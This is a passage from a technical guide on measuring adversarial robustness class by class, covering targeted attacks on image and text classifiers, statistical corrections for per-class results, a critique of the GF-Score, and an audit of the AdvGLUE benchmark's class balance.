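5. Round the pixels to whole numbers and check that the classifier still predicts the target.
6. Record the source class, the target class and the actual prediction, including for failed attacks.

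Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest successful change instead of fixing the bound. They minimised ‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ), where δ is the change to the image. If c is too small, the attack barely alters the image, and if c is too large, the size of the change counts for too little in the minimisation. They therefore searched for the smallest c for which the attack succeeded.

### Choosing the targets

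Carlini and Wagner compared three choices of target. Their "average case" is a random wrong class. For the other two, they attacked towards every wrong class and kept the one that was easiest to reach (the "best case") or hardest to reach (the "worst case"). Their attack always reached the target, so the table compares the average size of the change it needed, measured as an ℓ2 distance with pixel values from 0 to 1.

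| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The hardest target took three times as large a change as the easiest on CIFAR-10, and seven times as large on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures for the easiest and hardest targets come from an untargeted attack and an attack targeting the class that the model considered least likely. Carlini and Wagner describe approximating the easiest and hardest ImageNet targets with 100 random classes per image, to save time. Such a sample has about a one in ten chance of including an image's easiest target.

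These networks had no defence. When Carlini and Wagner limited the largest change to any pixel value instead, the hardest CIFAR-10 target needed a change of about 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. A test with the usual bound of 8 would probably have shown little difference between targets, because most attacks would have succeeded.

A poor attack can make a target class look well protected. Carlini and Wagner tested their attack with its loss computed from the classifier's probabilities instead of its raw scores. In one version of this test on MNIST, the attack reached the easiest target class for 80% of images, a random target for 44% and the hardest for 18%. With raw scores, all three rates were 100%.

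Testers can also choose targets by meaning. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, used language models and CLIP, a model that links text and images, to compare the names of ImageNet's classes. For each class, they stored the most similar and the least similar other class in a table, so every image of a class has the same two targets, whichever classifier the tester attacks.

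The experiments used five attacks on three image networks. With target classes chosen using CLIP, attacks reached the similar target 55% of the time and the dissimilar one 39% of the time. The share of images whose label changed to any other class differed far less, at 80% or more for similar targets and 77% for dissimilar ones. About half of the label changes for dissimilar targets were therefore to a class other than the target. Counting every changed label as a success would have hidden most of the effect of the choice of target.

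Testing on a few target classes can also give a misleading comparison between models. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports success rates for several CIFAR-100 targets on networks including ResNet, a convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer.

| Target class | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| Road | 14.6% | 93.1% |

The two networks would score almost equally on a test that targeted only "bicycle". The attacks used CLIP as a substitute for the networks under test, so ResNet's low rate for "road" may be partly due to attacks that transferred badly.

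Filus and Cruz-Duarte's table lists two targets for each class, so it covers at most 2,000 of ImageNet's 999,000 source-target pairs. Some classes may be neither the nearest nor the farthest neighbour of any other, so no attack would target them. To cover every target, a tester could put the 1,000 classes in random order and attack images of each class with the next ten classes as targets, wrapping around at the end. With five images per pair, this uses each of the 50,000 validation images once and gives every target class 50 attacks, which is enough for a rough result per target class but not per pair.

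### Using several targets in an untargeted test

Trying different targets can also strengthen an untargeted test. Ordinary projected gradient descent may move toward a wrong class that can never overtake the true one within the bound. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three classes and a single input value, where only lowering the value far enough causes an error. An attack from a random starting point has a 50% chance of going the right way, so at least one of two attempts succeeds 75% of the time. Aiming one attempt at each of the two wrong classes always produces an error.

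Their MultiTargeted attack extends this to more classes. At each restart, it picks the next wrong class t and tries to maximise

score of t − score of the true class.

Gowal and colleagues proved that one restart per wrong class is enough to find the best attack if the classifier's scores change linearly within the bound. Real networks are only roughly linear there, so the proof does not cover them, but adversarially trained networks are often close to linear. The table compares robust accuracy under the two attacks when both use the same amount of computation. The first two networks come from one research group, and the third was trained with TRADES.

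| Network | Ordinary attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |

MultiTargeted was slightly stronger on CIFAR-10 and slightly weaker on MNIST, where the network was less linear. On ImageNet, targeting only the two highest-scoring wrong classes was enough to beat the ordinary attack. An ImageNet network with extra "denoising" layers looked more robust than its standard version under the ordinary attack, but about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

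AutoAttack uses the same idea. Two of its attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image, so on ImageNet they don't try the other 990. One of these attacks looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Its untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which Croce and Hein found took too much computation for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

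The targeted form of the other attack, a version of projected gradient descent, gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted form in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Switching to the targeted form lowered robust accuracy from 32.0% to 27.7% for an ImageNet network, and from 48.4% to 35.9% for one CIFAR-10 defence. Some of this drop may come from extra runs, because the targeted form had nine per image and the untargeted form had five.

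Neither MultiTargeted nor AutoAttack measures robustness for each target class. They count any wrong prediction as a success and can stop at the first one. Their targeted losses also compare the target only with the true class. In the cat example, "truck" scores higher than "cat" partway through the attack, although the classifier predicts "dog". To get results for each target, a tester should use Carlini and Wagner's loss, continue with the remaining targets after one succeeds, and count only predictions of the chosen target.

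### Where untargeted attacks end up

Untargeted attacks mostly change a model's prediction to a similar class. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examined 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a model other than the one they were made for. In 71% of cases, the new prediction was one of the four classes the model had ranked just behind the correct one on the unaltered image.

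They also used ImageNet's hierarchy of classes to check how often an attack stayed within a broad group, such as one dog breed becoming another. The last column shows what would happen if attacks chose a wrong class at random.

| Group | Classes | Attacks that stayed in the group | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and relatives | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Cats and relatives | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
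| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

Dogs and their relatives made up 13% of the source images but 18% of the successful attacks. A group with many close neighbours can therefore be overrepresented among the successful attacks.

These results support AutoAttack's choice of the highest-scoring targets in an untargeted test, although they cover only transferred attacks with a loose bound. But the same choice can hide serious confusions. Suppose 180 of the 200 attacks on D succeed, with the classifier predicting C 170 times, B nine times and A once. If mistaking D for A is the dangerous error, it occurs in only 0.5% of these attacks, but attacks aimed at A might cause it 40% of the time. The untargeted attacks rarely ended in A because C was closer, so the 0.5% rate doesn't show that A is hard to reach.

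The wrong predictions also depend on the attack. *Almost for Free* (2026) tested attacks that apply a small image filter to ImageNet pictures. At a fainter setting, 39.1% of the successful attacks on one network made it predict "window screen". At a stronger setting, the most common class was "swing", with 20.1%. An even spread would give each class 0.1%. The two settings shared none of their five most common classes, so a count of wrong predictions does not reliably show which target classes are vulnerable.

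Sun, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2023), tried to even out this spread through training. They observed on CIFAR-10 that the classes that attacked images were most often mistaken for tended to be the least robust. For each training image, their method finds the last altered version that the classifier gets right and the first that it gets wrong. It then penalises the classifier if its confidence on these two versions is far from equal across all classes.

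The method lowered the worst class's error under projected gradient descent by about ten points on CIFAR-10, compared with standard adversarial training. It also adjusts the size of the training attack for each image, so the even spread of wrong predictions may not explain the whole gain. A tester only needs to spread the attempts evenly across targets, because forcing the wrong predictions into an even spread would hide real differences between targets.

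### Unequal effort and substitute models

New attacks on a missing class often come from a later run, perhaps with newer software or more restarts. The class can then look less robust than the others only because it was attacked harder. Suppose 60% of the images in each of two classes have an adversarial example within the bound, and each restart has a 30% chance of finding it. Measured robust accuracy would be 69% for a class attacked with two restarts and 42% for a class attacked with ten, even though the two classes are equally robust.

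Using the same number of steps and restarts for every class avoids this, but the number also has to be large enough. Sun and colleagues found that attacks on some CIFAR-10 classes need more steps on average than attacks on others, so a short attack makes those classes look more robust than they are. To check for this, a tester can double the steps for all classes on a small sample. If the measured robustness of any class falls noticeably, the original attack was too short.

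Testers who can't see inside the classifier use transfer attacks, which they make on a substitute model. That substitute can also distort the comparison between classes. Alecci and colleagues trained substitute and target models with class ratios from 50:50 to 20:80, and found that attacks could transfer much less well when the two models' ratios differed. Examples of the rarer class were also easier to attack than those of the common class, especially when the target had the 20:80 ratio. The attack sets contained equal numbers of examples from each class, all correctly classified before the attack, so their class mix does not explain the difference.

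A low success rate on one class may therefore reflect the substitute's training data. An evaluator can guard against this by training several substitutes with different class ratios and counting an example as broken if an attack from any of them works. Alecci and colleagues tested only tasks with two classes, and the pattern may differ with more classes.

They also found that the common class tended to need larger changes, and they advise attackers to tune the attack separately for each class. In their experiments, tuning mostly meant choosing the bound. A robustness tester who chose a different bound for each class would be measuring the classes under different threat models. Tuning the step size by class is acceptable if the bound stays the same and every class gets the same amount of tuning.

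### Attacks that change the true class

Some attacks change an example's true class and so expose no mistake. This is mainly a risk with text, with generated examples, and with loose bounds on how much an attack may change an example. Automatic attacks on text are especially unreliable. Cao and colleagues note that about 90% of those tried for AdvGLUE either changed the text's meaning or made the people checking them disagree.

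For their Tibetan attack set, they first dropped texts in which the number of single-character edits exceeded 10% of the text's length. Three people then rated how acceptable each remaining text was from 1 to 5, and a text stayed only if all three gave it a 4 or 5. Under the first rule, a text of fewer than ten characters can't pass with even one edit, so a class made up only of such texts would lose all its attacks.

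How the tester counts invalid attacks can change the result considerably. Suppose reviewers find that 60 of the 180 successful attacks on D had turned the example into a genuine C. Counting all 180 as successful gives a robust accuracy of 20/200, or 10%. Deleting the 60 examples gives 20/140, or 14%, but this removes source examples that a valid attack might have broken. Counting them as withstood gives 80/200, or 40%. The best solution is to attack those 60 examples again with a stricter limit on the changes. Without that, the tester can only report a range of 10% to 40%, and the true value could be even lower if a stronger attack would break some of the 20 examples that survived.

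## Reporting results by class and auditing a published benchmark

A report on a robustness test should give the reference mix, the number of examples in each class at each stage, and each class's robust accuracy with an interval. The table gives these figures for the four-class example after the new attacks on class D.

| Class | Weight in use | Labelled examples | Left after filtering | Attacked | Withstood | Robust accuracy (95% interval) |
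|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1,000 | 550 | 550 | 385 | 70% (66–74%) |
| B | 30% | 600 | 350 | 350 | 210 | 60% (55–65%) |
| C | 20% | 360 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40% (31–50%) |
| D | 10% | 40 | 0 | 200 | 20 | 10% (7–15%) |

Overall robust accuracy is 55% (interval 52–58%) when classes are weighted by how often they occur in use, and 45% (42–48%) when they are weighted equally. Reporting both figures shows how much the result depends on the weights. Readers with a different class mix can calculate their own figure from the last column.

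The zero in D's row shows that the filters removed every example of the class and that its result comes from examples added later. Without those added examples, the table should still include D, list its result as "unknown", and give the overall figure as a range of 54% to 64%. If there are 1,000 classes, the full table can go in a separate file, but the main text should still name the empty classes.

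Testers should also report any class they left out on purpose. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) do this in *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers. They state that they attacked only the toxic texts in their three datasets of abusive comments. They also mention that someone might attack harmless texts to trick another user into posting one that sets off an abuse filter and gets that user banned.

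### Chance and the worst class

The lowest class result in a report tends to understate that class's true robust accuracy, even when every class has plenty of examples. Suppose ten classes all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and the tester attacks 100 examples of each. On average, the lowest class will score about 42% and the highest about 58%. There is a 25% chance that at least one class's ordinary 95% interval lies entirely below 50%. With 1,000 classes at the same true accuracy and five examples each, about 31 classes would score 0%.

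One remedy is to use simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to contain the true values for all classes at once. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error equally among the classes. With ten classes, each interval needs 99.5% confidence, so the margin for 100 examples grows from about 10 points to 14. With 1,000 classes, the margins are roughly double their uncorrected size. A class that fails all five of its attacks could still have a true robust accuracy of up to 88%.

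Simultaneous intervals also give a range for the true worst-class robust accuracy, from the lowest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. In the four-class example, the interval for D is 6–17% and the one for C starts at 29%, so D is the weakest class and the true worst-class robust accuracy is between 6% and 17%.

The other remedy, as after a pilot, is to retest the suspected classes and report only the new results for them. In the 1,000-class case, a tester who had used five of ImageNet's 50 validation images per class could attack the other 45 for each of the 31 classes that scored zero. That takes 1,395 attacks, compared with 45,000 for all the classes, and gives a margin of error of about 15 points per class. A class that wasn't retested could still be weaker.

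### Noise in measures of inequality

Chance also inflates measures of how much classes differ. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined measures that compare a model's performance across groups of people, such as the gap between the best and worst group. Sampling error raised all of them, especially when some groups were small. For the variance between groups, they give the size of the error:

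expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the group results.

In the example with ten equal classes, each result has a standard error of 5 points, so the measured variance will average 25 even though the true variance is zero. Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects this. Amerehi and Healy measured a standard deviation of 15.8 points across ImageNet classes under attack, which the same correction lowers to about 14.6.

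Testers often calculate intervals by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing from their own results and recalculating the measure each time. Each draw adds sampling error. In the ten-class example, the variance would average about 50 across the draws, even further from the true value of zero. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the error twice, once for the original sample and once for the redrawing. In an income dataset, this correction removed differences between groups that had looked statistically significant. They also warn that dropping small groups to avoid the problem excludes them from the analysis.

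### The GF-Score

Shah and colleagues proposed the GF-Score in April 2026 to measure differences in robustness between classes without running attacks. It splits an earlier measure by class, the GREAT Score, which Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, calculate from a classifier's confidence on generated images. For an image with true class y, the score is

g = √(π/2) × max(confidence in y − highest confidence in any other class, 0).

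The GREAT Score is an average over many generated images, with each image's class chosen at random. On a picture of a cat, a classifier that is 70% confident in "cat" and 20% confident in "dog" scores 1.25 times the gap of 0.5, or about 0.63. A misclassified image scores zero, and the maximum is about 1.25. Computing the GREAT Score takes only one run of the classifier per image, which made it up to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

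Li and colleagues present the average as a guaranteed lower limit on the ℓ2 change an attacker needs, at least for images like the generated ones. But the score uses only the classifier's output on the image itself, so it doesn't measure how quickly that output changes when the image is altered slightly. An undefended network that is 95% confident in the right class and 3% confident in the next scores 1.15, yet Carlini and Wagner needed an average ℓ2 change of only 0.17 to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The score is therefore better treated as a measure of confidence than as a guarantee, though it often tracks robustness among defended models.

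The GF-Score averages g separately for each class. The weighted average of the class scores equals the overall score, just as overall robust accuracy is a weighted average of the r_k. Shah and colleagues confirmed this for all 22 of their models with no numerical error. This checks their software rather than the score, since any average can be split this way.

They summarise the class scores with four measures. The table shows these measures for the robust accuracies of the four-class example and its rival from the earlier comparison.

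| Measure | Calculation | Example classifier | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best class minus worst class | 60 points | 22 points |
| Normalised Gini | Average gap over all pairs of classes ÷ (2 × mean) | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Worst class | Lowest class result | 10% | 40% |
| Penalised average | Mean minus half the range | 15% | 39.5% |

The average gap in the Gini includes each class paired with itself, where the gap is zero. None of the four measures uses the reference mix, so the worst class counts the same however rare it is.

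All 22 models come from RobustBench, 17 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. Among the CIFAR-10 models, "cat" was the weakest class in 13 and "dog" in the other four, and "automobile" was the strongest class in ten.

Shah and colleagues adjust a temperature to bring the overall scores closer to RobustBench's ranking. The temperature is a number that makes all of a classifier's confidences more or less extreme, and they choose the one whose scores best match the models' ranking by accuracy on unaltered images. For CIFAR-10, this raised the rank correlation with RobustBench from 0.66 to 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings. For ImageNet, the correlation rose from 0.90 to 1.00, but with five models, that increase comes from correcting the order of one pair.

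This method assumes that models with higher ordinary accuracy are also more robust. Shah and colleagues accept that this may hold only among similar defences, and the assumption fails for RobustBench's undefended CIFAR-10 network, which has high ordinary accuracy but no robustness. The ImageNet comparison also mixes two threat models, since the GREAT Score concerns ℓ2 changes and RobustBench tested those five models with an ℓ∞ bound. The paper mentions both standard test images and generated ones, and it is unclear which produced the class scores.

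### Are more robust models less equal?

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to have larger differences between classes. They base this on the range, which mostly rises with the overall score. But when measured by the normalised Gini, the differences in their CIFAR-10 results tend to be smaller in more robust models, as four of the 17 models illustrate.

| Model | Overall score | Range | Normalised Gini | Worst class |
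|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding_MMA | 0.086 | 0.127 | 0.218 | 0.039 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | 0.234 | 0.327 | 0.024 |
| Rebuffi_R18 | 0.302 | 0.326 | 0.193 | 0.121 |
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.105 | 0.335 |

Ding_MMA has a small range mainly because all its scores are low. Its best class still scores more than four times as high as its worst, while for Augustin_WRN_ext the ratio is about two.

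The next table gives the rank correlations across all 17 models, calculated from the published scores. The second column ranks the models by their robust accuracy on RobustBench instead, which avoids comparing the GREAT Score with measures derived from it.

| Measure | Correlation with overall score | Correlation with robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Range | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Normalised Gini | −0.81 | −0.67 |
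| Worst class | +0.93 | +0.74 |

More robust models therefore tend to have larger gaps in absolute terms but smaller gaps relative to their average, so they are "less equal" only when equality is measured by the range. Their weakest classes also tend to score higher, which usually makes them the better choice for someone worried about the weakest class.

The ImageNet models follow the same pattern, but their class scores are much less certain. Shah and colleagues' formula gives a margin of 0.41 for each class score, which doubles to 0.82 for the range, but the caption of their chart gives the range a margin of about 0.35. The five measured ranges are all between 1.13 and 1.23, so they differ by far less than either margin. Two models have a worst-class score of 0.000, but with so few images, the true scores may not be zero.

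### How AdvGLUE was built

AdvGLUE, the 2021 benchmark of altered texts, is useful to audit because Wang and colleagues published its class counts. It covers five tasks from GLUE, an older collection of English-language tests. In one task, the classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and in another it decides whether two questions from the website Quora are equivalent. In the other three, it decides whether one text follows from another or answers a question.

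Wang and colleagues took 1,000 source examples from the development set of each large GLUE task and used the whole development set for each small one. They attacked three models based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa and kept only attacks that fooled all three. They also dropped word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Changing one word in a text of six words or fewer exceeds that limit, so a class with many short texts would lose more examples.

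They estimate that filtering out attacks with low transfer or too many changed words removed 60% to 80% of the attacks. Their detailed table for word-level attacks gives higher averages, from 77% to 85% depending on the task. Five people then checked each remaining example, and it was kept only if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original. For question pairs, only about 5% of the successful word-level attacks passed all the filters.

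Wang and colleagues then added examples from other sources, including some written by people. They put about 90% of the collection into a hidden test set of 4,978 examples and published the rest as a development set. The table compares the class shares in the test set with those in GLUE's development sets.

| Task | Class | Share in GLUE | Share in AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
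| Film reviews (SST-2) | Positive | 51% | 58% | 830 of 1,420 |
| Question pairs (QQP) | Equivalent | 37% | 30% | 125 of 422 |
| Answer in the sentence (QNLI) | Yes | 49% | 41% | 394 of 968 |
| One text follows from another (RTE) | Yes | 53% | 40% | 123 of 304 |
| Same, with three answers (MNLI) | Follows | 35% | 38% | 706 of 1,864 |

No class is empty, but class shares changed by up to 12 percentage points. The published losses are broken down by task and type of attack but not by class, so the cause is unclear. Attacks may have worked better on some classes, or the filters may have removed more examples from others.

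Some subsets are much less balanced than the whole. AdvGLUE includes 57 examples from AdvSQuAD, a set that adds distracting sentences to reading-comprehension texts. The correct label for all 57 is "no", meaning that the sentence paired with the question does not answer it. A model that always predicted "no" would score 100% on them. FreeLB, a version of RoBERTa trained to resist attacks, has the highest published score on them, 64.9%. Its higher score could reflect better comprehension or just a tendency to predict "no".

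Results for a single type of attack can also be based on very few examples. One type has only 17 question pairs. If these have the same class shares as the full set, the two questions would be equivalent in about five pairs.

### Recovering results by class

AdvGLUE's published results do not include accuracy by class. For question pairs, however, readers can calculate it from two figures that Wang and colleagues do publish, the accuracy and the F1 score. F1 here measures performance on the "equivalent" class. If t is the share of all pairs that are equivalent and that the model labels correctly, then

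F1 = 2t ÷ (2t + 1 − accuracy),

because 1 − accuracy is the share of all errors. Solving for t gives

t = F1 × (1 − accuracy) ÷ (2 × (1 − F1)).

BERT has an accuracy of 37.91% and an F1 of 16.56%, so t is 0.1656 × 0.6209 ÷ 1.6688, or 6.2%, which is 26 of the 422 pairs. Since 125 pairs are equivalent, BERT's accuracy on that class is 26/125, or 21%. It labels 160 pairs correctly in total, so the other 134 come from the 297 pairs that are not equivalent, an accuracy of 45% on that class.

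The same calculation gives whole numbers of pairs, within rounding error, for all ten published models, which suggests the method is sound. The table shows four of these models and two hypothetical ones that give every pair the same answer. SMART (RoBERTa) is RoBERTa with another form of robust training.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Equivalent pairs correct | Other pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
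| BERT | 37.9% | 16.6% | 21% | 45% |
| DeBERTa | 60.4% | 48.0% | 62% | 60% |
| T5 | 63.0% | 55.7% | 78% | 57% |
| SMART (RoBERTa) | 64.2% | 44.3% | 48% | 71% |
| Always "not equivalent" | 70.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always "equivalent" | 29.6% | 45.7% | 100% | 0% |

T5 has the highest F1 of the ten real models, and SMART (RoBERTa) has the highest accuracy, by only five pairs. SMART's lead depends on the class mix. T5 would lead on accuracy by 64.6% to 62.6% with the class shares of GLUE's development set, and by 67.5% to 59.5% with the classes weighted equally.

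Always answering "not equivalent" gives a higher accuracy than any of the ten models, and always answering "equivalent" gives a higher F1 than eight of them. The models can still be useful despite these results, because the benchmark contains only attacks that fooled earlier models, including a version of BERT. Neither accuracy nor F1 alone is enough to judge a model on this set.

For AdvGLUE's other tasks, Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so readers can calculate only a range for the accuracy on each class. For example, DeBERTa gets 64 of the 304 RTE examples wrong. Its accuracy on the 123 examples where one text follows from the other could be anywhere from 48%, if all the errors were in that class, to 100%, if none were.

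### AdvGLUE in 2026

AdvGLUE is still in use, but results on it are often reported in less detail than the original ones. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 46 tests used to evaluate more than 120 language models. The paper lists 576 AdvGLUE examples, which matches the size of the public development set if only one of the two parts of MNLI is counted. The development set contains 78 question pairs, 32 of them equivalent.

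Deniz and colleagues report accuracy for each task but not F1, so readers can't work out accuracy on each class. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, classified 53 of 78 question pairs correctly (67.95%), but its accuracy on the equivalent pairs could be anywhere from 22% to 100%. The development set has also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen it during training.

They also use a much larger successor, AdvGLUE++, with 38,054 examples, and again report one accuracy per task. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, uses three tasks from AdvGLUE++ and measures how much accuracy falls from the original texts to the altered ones, a figure that also depends on the class mix.

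Changes to a text can also push a language model towards the same answer every time. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested this by deleting or shuffling words instead of attacking the models. With all nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 93% of RTE examples, compared with 59% on the original texts. If a model always gives the same answer, its accuracy equals the share of examples in that class. One of the older published RTE scores they tried to reproduce was exactly 131 out of 277, the share of one class.

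To separate this effect from a real loss of information, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract each answer's average score across all examples from its score on each one before choosing the model's answer. On MNLI with nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its advantage over guessing when measured by ordinary accuracy, and 49% after this correction.

### Warning signs in a published result

| Warning sign | Possible problem | What to check |
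|---|---|---|
| No counts by class | A class may be empty | Compare the labels in the data with the classifier's full list of classes |
| Only the final class counts appear | Filters may have changed the class mix | Compare the final shares with those in the source data |
| The number of examples differs between models | The tester may have kept only those each model got right | Find the accuracy before the attack for each class |
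| Every example fooled an earlier model | The result is not robust accuracy on ordinary source examples | Look for a log that includes the failed attacks |
| Some classes score 0% and others 100% | The classes may be too thin | Calculate how many would do so by chance if all were equally robust |
| A range or Gini has no margin of error | Sampling error may explain much of it | Subtract the sampling error from the variance between classes |
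| A score equals the share of one class | The model may always give the same answer | Count how often it gives each answer |
| A constant answer would beat the models | The score may depend heavily on the class mix | Recalculate it with equal weights |
| Accuracy and F1 favour different models | The models may be strong on different classes | Recover the class results from the two scores |
| All examples of one attack type have the same label | The result covers only one class | Look for the same attack on the other classes |
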